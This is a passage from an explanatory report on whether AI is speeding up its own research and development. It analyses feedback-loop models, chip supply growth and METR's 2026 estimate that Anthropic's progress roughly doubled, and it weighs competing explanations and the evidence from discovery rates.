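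The other way around the limit is to get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate from earlier in 2026 that global AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's newer *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) gives a slower rate. It estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Local opposition, power shortages and limits on investors' money could slow growth further. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

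A growing chip supply can sustain a loop that would otherwise fade. Suppose r is 1, σ is 1 and labour has a third of the weight in research. With a fixed chip supply, software growth would slow. If the chip supply doubles every nine months, both experiments and AI researchers become more numerous. Software growth then settles at 1/(1 − ⅓), or 1.5, times the growth rate of the chip supply, so software doubles every six months. Even if only experiments mattered, software would double every nine months. The exception is the case in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, where the number of experiments never rises because useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs and companies enlarge those runs as fast as their chip stock grows.

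### What sets a minimum time per round

Some parts of a round take time no matter how many researchers and chips a company has. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. A training run of 500,000 one-second steps lasts almost six days. The largest runs take months, because they need far more computation than the available chips can do in a week. After training, the company has to test whether the model is better and safe to use, and a test made up of week-long tasks may take days.

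More efficient training can shorten a run or produce a better model, but the company has to choose how to divide the gain. If a new method halves the computation needed, the company can train an equally good model in half the time. If it uses the whole saving to train a more capable model, the run takes as long as before.

With a fixed stock of chips, a one-month round also allows only a third as many experiments as a three-month round. If progress depends mainly on the number of experiments, each one-month round brings about a third of the gain, and yearly growth stays much the same. Shorter rounds help more when each new model makes noticeably better use of experiments, because the company then benefits from that model sooner.

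The minimum length of a round differs between parts of the loop. AIDE² tried about 12 new versions of its scaffold a day, a large training run takes months, and new chips can take years. Agents may therefore quickly use up the easy improvements around one model, then have to wait for the next model before progress picks up again. Growth from one model to the next could still be exponential or, for a while, faster. But by Ord's result, it can't be singular as long as every round has a minimum length.

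Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, with computing power held constant, AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year, and might exceed ten times. It rules out thirty times unless there is a major change in how AI works. If σ is below 1, even this faster progress would slow once additional AI labour stopped helping, and the growth of the chip supply would then largely determine how fast software could improve.

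## What has been measured at AI companies up to late 2026

Estimates of how far AI could speed up its own development depend on figures that only AI companies have. Some of those figures became public in 2026, but people often confuse three findings: that AI does more of the work, that progress is faster, and that the growth rate keeps rising because of feedback.

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 10 points a year on a capability index. If AI comes to write 90% of the code and the models still gain 10 points a year, progress is no faster. If they gain a steady 20 points a year instead, progress is twice as fast. An intelligence explosion would require the yearly gain to keep rising, say to 20, 40 and then 80 points, because better AI does better research. On a logarithmic index like Epoch's, even a steady 20 points a year is exponential growth.

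### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published several figures on the work its models do. By mid-2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that went into the company's software, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This test covers one narrow task and doesn't measure how much faster research as a whole became.

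Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, argues that the rise still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. The result depends on the weight of code in a researcher's output. If that weight, used as an exponent, is one third and the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2.

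Asking staff how much AI helps them is less reliable. In May 2026, METR reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay called a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

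According to METR, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the company's research by launching and monitoring the training of a "speculator", a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. OpenAI said the resulting improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient. This contributed to AI development, but one example doesn't show whether OpenAI's progress has sped up.

Google DeepMind's figures show that AI can do much more of the work without any visible acceleration in progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, yet its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational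 investment.

However, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *The News International*. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

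METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

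METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes roughly two years of its earlier progress in one year, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

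The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it leaves out the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and what to assume about how task difficulty varies. With different choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers gave a lower figure of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

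METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence beyond the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. It is uncertain how much of this speedup carries over to less clearly defined work.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried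 far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

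Anthropic's own estimates had been moving towards the same figure. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and warned that its most concrete tests no longer captured all the improvement. Brinsa adds that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold acceleration, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

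The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met only if AI is plausibly the cause of the faster pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

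### Other explanations for the faster pace

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. The post points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later.

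Epoch AI provides some support for this. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is also consistent with one company catching up.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, giving non-AI factors a large role in late 2025, but disagrees about why progress was still fast a year later. The sustained faster pace doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI's progress also stayed at its new pace after 2024. METR's case for AI as the main cause therefore depends heavily on the redacted evidence, and nostalgebraist's explanation remains plausible to readers who can't see that evidence.

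Another possibility is that much of the apparent acceleration was a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models, which appeared in spring 2026, scored unusually well. In May 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the result might be a fluke or come from an unusually large increase in training computation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Todd doubted that feedback from AI research was the cause.

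Data from later, unreleased models make a jump alone less likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that these data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump combined with faster growth is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted quite well.

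### Time horizons and discoveries

METR's time horizon measures whether models are becoming able to do longer research tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

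Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. The recent trend is steeper than the earlier one, although the tasks have changed as the old ones became too easy. The faster growth is evidence that a capability useful for research is improving faster than before. It doesn't show how much sooner a company produces its next model, or whether AI's own research caused the improvement.

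If AI were greatly speeding up research in general, discoveries outside AI companies might also become more frequent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an increase in public records up to August and found results that differ greatly between fields.

| Field | What changed | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by early August 2026, against 6 in all of 2025 | Sharp acceleration |
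| Mathematics | AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture | Probable acceleration, hard to measure |
| Algorithm optimisation | None of seven series, including small-model training and chess programs, clearly sped up | No clear acceleration |

Some of these counts overstate the value of what people found. Recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but those that attackers exploited rose by only 10%. In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, but this is weak evidence of how many were important. The study's records end in August, before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. That problem was on three of the lists that METR checked.

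Algorithm optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research, so its lack of acceleration is the most relevant result. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year from software alone since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. On the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the total gain. Progress there has been steady since September 2025 after several slow months, but METR couldn't tell whether unacknowledged use of AI had helped.

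METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because experiments had suggested that language models were good at such problems. One possible explanation is that companies spend heavily on finding vulnerabilities. Another is that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, and at least one has limited the help its public models give with AI development. The public record therefore doesn't rule out a large acceleration inside the companies, but it provides no independent evidence of one.

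### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the labour

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Overall progress comes from growth in training computation and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two to four and computation still contributes one, software must contribute three, three times as much as before. If software had instead contributed two-thirds of the old total, the same doubling would require its contribution to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra puts the increase at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

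Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments count equally in producing better software, so research effort is the square root of their product. Without more computing power, labour must rise fourfold to double research effort and ninefold to triple it.

The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The table shows how much labour would have to increase under the same type of formula.

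| Weight of labour in research | For 2.5 times the software progress | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 16-fold | 27-fold |
| One half | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| Two thirds | 4-fold | 5-fold |

AI's contribution has to keep increasing to hold progress at twice the old pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner while their number keeps growing at about its old rate. Cotra estimates that after several months at this pace, AI may have made research labour about ten times as productive. Each researcher would then do ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

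Cotra notes that this estimate is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But the staff gave their answers as emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR gave the result little weight. Equally reasonable assumptions could also have put the calculated figure well below or above ten, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

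### Whether the growth rate keeps rising

Cotra then asks what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better models making researchers still faster. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that METR's estimate is right, that AI caused most of the acceleration, and that further gains in capability will keep raising research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

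Compounding makes a large difference even over a short period. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in two years. If it continued at that pace, it would make 3.5 years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in the next 21 months. If its pace instead doubled after every two years' worth of progress, the next three doublings' worth of work would take 12, 6 and 3 months, so it would make six years' worth in the same time. This example is simpler than Cotra's forecast, but it makes the same crucial assumption that the pace keeps rising.

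METR's published estimate compares the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate afterward, so it doesn't show a continually rising pace. nostalgebraist reads the noisy public data as showing that Anthropic's progress on the index was roughly linear both before and after the change. One increase followed by a steady rate is evidence of faster exponential growth, which could continue without becoming an explosion.

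The estimated gain in labour productivity may also be too small to sustain acceleration. On dprkay's version of the graph, Anthropic's models gain about 29 index points a year. If research labour became ten times as productive in one year, each point raised productivity by about 8%, roughly half the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated is needed for acceleration to sustain itself. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index may have a different scale from Epoch's.

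*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson sees METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. In the feedback loop, better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

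Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than expected, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have increased research labour greatly. There is less new evidence about the second stage. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, in which extra labour hardly helps. However, computing power might still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and many future algorithms may help only in larger training runs. The third stage also looks slightly stronger, because some of the acceleration seems to have come without more research effort. Davidson concludes that the outcome "could still go either way".

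METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This makes Cotra's extrapolation harder to dismiss. But METR wasn't confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Even without a bottleneck, the pace could stay at twice the old one rather than keep rising.

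### What researchers expected in 2025

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly expected AI systems to develop from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies.

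The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed. Company researchers may have known more about unreleased systems, or been more optimistic about their own work. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal use. Some of the most important data in METR's assessment later came from Anthropic's unreleased models.

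At the time of the interviews, Field and colleagues wrote that AI systems had not yet been able to improve recursively. Since then, small systems have improved their own scaffolds, and METR has concluded that AI probably speeds up model development at Anthropic. Recursive self-improvement has probably begun by the broad definition, which allows people to still do much of the work. Full automation had not arrived by October 2026. METR judged that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.
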